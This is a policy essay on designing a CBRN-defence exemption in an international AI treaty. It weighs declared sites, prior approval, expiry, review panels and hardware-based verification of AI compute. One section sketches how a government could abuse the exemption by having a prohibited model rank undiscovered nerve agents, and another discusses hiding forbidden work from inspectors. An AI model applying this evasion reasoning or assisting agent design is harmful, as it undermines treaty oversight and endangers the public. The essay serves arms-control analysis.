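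No instrument can yet distinguish permitted AI from prohibited AI the way inspectors could distinguish some missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors once measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, whereas permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that would tell them apart.

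An exemption is easier to limit if it covers laboratories that work on defence against nerve agents rather than military AI in general, because these laboratories are few and fairly isolated from other military activity. Drafters can require exempt AI to run only in such laboratories.

### How exempt work drowns out the alarms

An example with invented numbers shows why declaring those places matters. Suppose a treaty covers 100 laboratories, two of which secretly do forbidden work. Monitoring sets off an alarm at 90% of laboratories doing forbidden work and, by mistake, at 5% of the others. On average, the two guilty laboratories cause 1.8 alarms and the 98 innocent ones cause 4.9, so inspectors who follow up every alarm find a violation on about 27% of visits.

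Now suppose that 20 of the innocent laboratories do exempt defence work that looks identical to the forbidden kind. They cause 18 alarms, and the other 78 innocent laboratories cause 3.9. Only 8% of alarms now point to a violation, so inspectors would have to make about 13 visits to find one, and most of those visits would be to laboratories doing exempt defence work.

Finally, suppose the 20 exempt laboratories declare themselves, and inspections clear nine in ten of their alarms. That leaves 1.8 alarms from exempt work, and the share of alarms that are real returns to 24%.

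| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exempt work | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| 20 exempt laboratories, undeclared | 1.8 | 21.9 | 8% |
| 20 exempt laboratories, declared and inspected | 1.8 | 5.7 | 24% |

Declaration undoes almost all of the damage, even though it doesn't improve the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't include this effect, because its monitors can miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state.

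The example omits the most obvious way to cheat, which is to hide forbidden work inside a declared site. If one of the two guilty laboratories registers as exempt, and inspectors mistakenly clear nine in ten of its alarms too, the chance that an alarm leads them to it falls from 90% to 9%. The example also leaves out secret sites that nobody monitors and assumes cheats never learn what sets off the alarms. Nobody knows the real error rates for AI. Still, the risk of false declarations suggests that a treaty should allow very few exempt sites and have inspectors examine each one closely.

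### Few sites, declared in advance

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited nationwide missile defences but let the United States and the Soviet Union defend two sites each, later reduced to one. Compliance was easy to check because the radars and launchers were so large. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States could quickly detect that the radar was in a prohibited location, but the exception for space tracking helped the Soviet government deny the violation for six years.

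Limits on location suit AI better than limits on quantity, such as the chemical convention's one-tonne ceiling, because copying a model costs almost nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give states 120 days to register and consolidate every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). That threshold is meant to stop people from training powerful models, but someone could still run a stolen nerve-agent model on a few chips, so a site limit for CBRN work also needs strict rules on copying.

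Armies may object that listing their sites would show enemies what to target. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in the START I treaty of 1991 by exchanging coordinates and site diagrams under a classified agreement. An AI treaty could likewise keep its register confidential.

### Permission before use

Under the EU's AI Act, police can use live facial recognition in public only if their member state has passed a law that allows it. They must first assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use they need approval from a judge or an independent authority, who must find it necessary and proportionate and limit it to a particular time, place and set of people. In an emergency the police can start immediately, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.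 They also notify two national regulators of each use, and the European Commission publishes yearly totals without operational secrets.

Much of this would work for a defence laboratory. A judge with a security clearance can ask why a project needs a model that designs poisons, and whether a less dangerous one would do. Other countries could learn something about the size of a programme from yearly totals without learning which poisons its soldiers can't survive.

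The emergency rule is a poor fit, however. Police can delete a face match, but deleting the design of a new nerve agent doesn't make a chemist who has read it forget it. Emergency use should probably be allowed only after an actual attack or accident, when doctors need a treatment within hours, and only at a site the state has already declared.

Rivals also have little reason to trust a judge the other government appointed. In the institute's draft treaty, an international technical body would authorise exceptions for activities such as safety testing and medical technology, and the United States or China could veto any exception. Few armed forces would let a rival veto their research on antidotes. More realistically, a national authority would approve each project and the state would notify international inspectors, who could challenge it.

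### Who decides what security requires

Trade law shows how outsiders can review a security exemption without taking over a country's defence policy. The GATT, the main trade agreement, lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. For decades governments argued over whether this clause was self-judging, meaning that a government invoking it could decide for itself whether it applied.

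In 2016 Russia restricted road and rail shipments that crossed its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security, and the United States agreed. In April 2019 a panel ruled that it, rather than Russia, could decide whether an emergency existed. Russia could define its own security interests, but only in good faith, and its measures had to be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

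This division of labour would suit a CBRN exemption quite well. A government could decide which poisons it fears, and a panel could decide whether the project was plausibly meant for protection. The panel would not need to know the army's war plans.

But review constrains only a government that accepts the result. In December 2022 other WTO panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to let the WTO judge its national security and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never took effect. An AI treaty could set an automatic penalty for ignoring a ruling, such as loss of the exemption. A state might then leave the treaty, but it would have to do so openly.

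### Exemptions that expire

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is an unusually good comparison because it contains two exemptions for the same chemical. Rich countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. Governments could request exemptions for farmers who had no good alternative, but the requests were for particular years and an expert committee reviewed them. The American allowance fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 in 2016, after which the United States stopped requesting exemptions. A separate exemption, for fumigating goods in quarantine or before shipment, has no end date, and the world still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year under it.

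Expiry was one cause of this difference, because farmers who had to justify their exemption repeatedly had a strong reason to look for substitutes, and they found some. Another cause was that quarantine officers had fewer substitutes to choose from.

Defence programmes would respond less readily, because the threat of nerve agents won't expire. Renewal could easily become routine. And if any single member could block it, a hostile government could end its rival's antidote research by voting no. A sensible compromise is to let permission lapse after a fixed period unless the state applies again, and to let an expert panel refuse renewal only by a large majority.

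### A core with no exemption

Some rules allow no exception even in war. The 1984 Convention against Torture provides that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, and that a superior's order is no excuse. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency, but not the protection against torture.

The absolute wording of the ban on torture did not stop governments from torturing people. In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, while insisting that it did not torture. The lawyers could not invoke an exemption, so they narrowed the definition. The ban still had some value, because officials had to rely on an argument that the department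 withdrew in 2004, whereas an exemption for emergencies would have given them a respectable one.

The definitions in an AI treaty would face the same pressure. The treaty's core should therefore describe conduct that is hard to redefine, such as "developing a chemical weapon", which has an established legal meaning that "dangerous AI" lacks.

### A model clause, and how to abuse it

An exemption for CBRN defence that combined these devices might read as follows:

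1. A state may use an AI system that this treaty otherwise prohibits to develop detection, protective equipment or medical treatment against chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It may do so only at two declared sites, on computers with no outside connection. No copy of the system, and no weapon design it produces, may leave them.
3. An independent national authority must approve each project in advance. The state must notify the treaty's inspectors within 30 days.
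4. Each site must keep tamper-evident logs of queries and copies, and let inspectors check them by methods that protect military secrets.
5. Approval lapses after one year. A panel elected by the parties may refuse renewal by a two-thirds majority, and settles disputes over whether a project is protective.
6. No emergency permits a state to use such a system to develop a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, or to run a system that its staff cannot shut down.

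The last paragraph omits nuclear weapons because the states that have them would otherwise refuse to sign. The clause also makes work harder for honest researchers. The Texas chemists who were looking for protection against nerve agents, for example, would have to take any work with a prohibited model to one of the two sites.

A government that wanted a new nerve agent could exploit this clause for years without breaking it. It would open a project on future threats, and its scientists would ask the model which undiscovered agents would defeat today's antidotes, because they can't prepare for poisons they don't know about. They would then ask which of those agents would be practical to use, because there is little point in preparing for the others. Each question would have a protective reason, and the national authority, whose members the government chose, would approve them all. After three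 years the site would have a ranked list of new weapons and a couple of antidotes that had received little effort. The files would stay in the building, but the chemists would remember the best entries. If another laboratory then made one of those agents for the army, the government would clearly have broken both treaties, but the inspectors would be watching the first site.

Inspectors could make this harder by adapting the chemical convention's rule that quantities must fit the stated purpose. They could compare the number of poisons a site has designed with the number of antidotes, masks and detectors it has tested against them. A laboratory with 400 new poisons and two antidotes would have to justify the gap. The government could pad the figures with worthless antidote studies, but real tests take time and money, and specialists on the panel might notice that the studies weren't serious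 attempts to find an antidote. The panel could also require separate approval for any question about how to store or deliver an agent.

### Inspecting a classified computer

The fourth paragraph of the clause would be the hardest to carry out, because armies would resist showing anyone their logs. Recent research on checking AI agreements includes some ideas for dealing with this, but governments could use few of them now.

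The institute's draft treaty doesn't exempt military data centres, but it allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Its commentary acknowledges that other members may find this unfair. Lighter inspection is a much better concession than an exemption, because the ban still applies. But an urgent inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own army, which is a serious gap. The draft partly compensates by forbidding states to hide evidence from one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

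Special hardware might let an army prove compliance without revealing its work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to verify what the chip has done. A military data centre could remain cut off from outside networks and release only a minimal statement that it had followed the rules. One of the paper's examples is a biological laboratory that wants to prove it isn't training a powerful AI model on dangerous data.

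Checking a limit on training is easier than proving that a laboratory asks only protective questions, because a processor can measure how much training took place, while a chemist's motives are hard to verify. Aarne and Petrie list as an open problem how to translate arms-control promises into rules that hardware can check. They also ask how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chips in its drones when a war begins. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* predicts that such hardware will take several years to develop and deploy.

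Another method is meant to detect forbidden work hidden inside a declared site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to let the operator of a group of computers prove that it ran nothing undeclared. This would catch a secret project left out of the operator's records, but not the threat-assessment project described above, which the government declares and calls protective. It also can't find computers that nobody has declared.

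*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance that could back one another up. Three use hardware and can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff, and governments could start using them much sooner. However, a small team of loyal officers may not include anyone willing to blow the whistle.

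All six methods are designed for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Baker and colleagues list limits on specialised military models among the rules states might want to check, but they warn that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Designing poisons is probably one such use, since the 2022 drug-discovery experiment took only a few hours.

Research on better AI methods is also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 possible ways of checking, including sting operations, interviews and AI tools that read a laboratory's code and report only violations.

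Some simpler measures look more useful for a CBRN exemption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, much as American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. With only two exempt sites per country, permanent inspectors would be affordable, and over time they would learn what normal protective work looks like.

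Engineers have mostly left to others the question of whether an army would admit foreign inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI agreements by controlling chips, assesses only technical feasibility and sets aside objections about sovereignty. A government might accept inspectors at a specialised laboratory but refuse them at a cyber command, where the computers being inspected may also hold plans for current operations.
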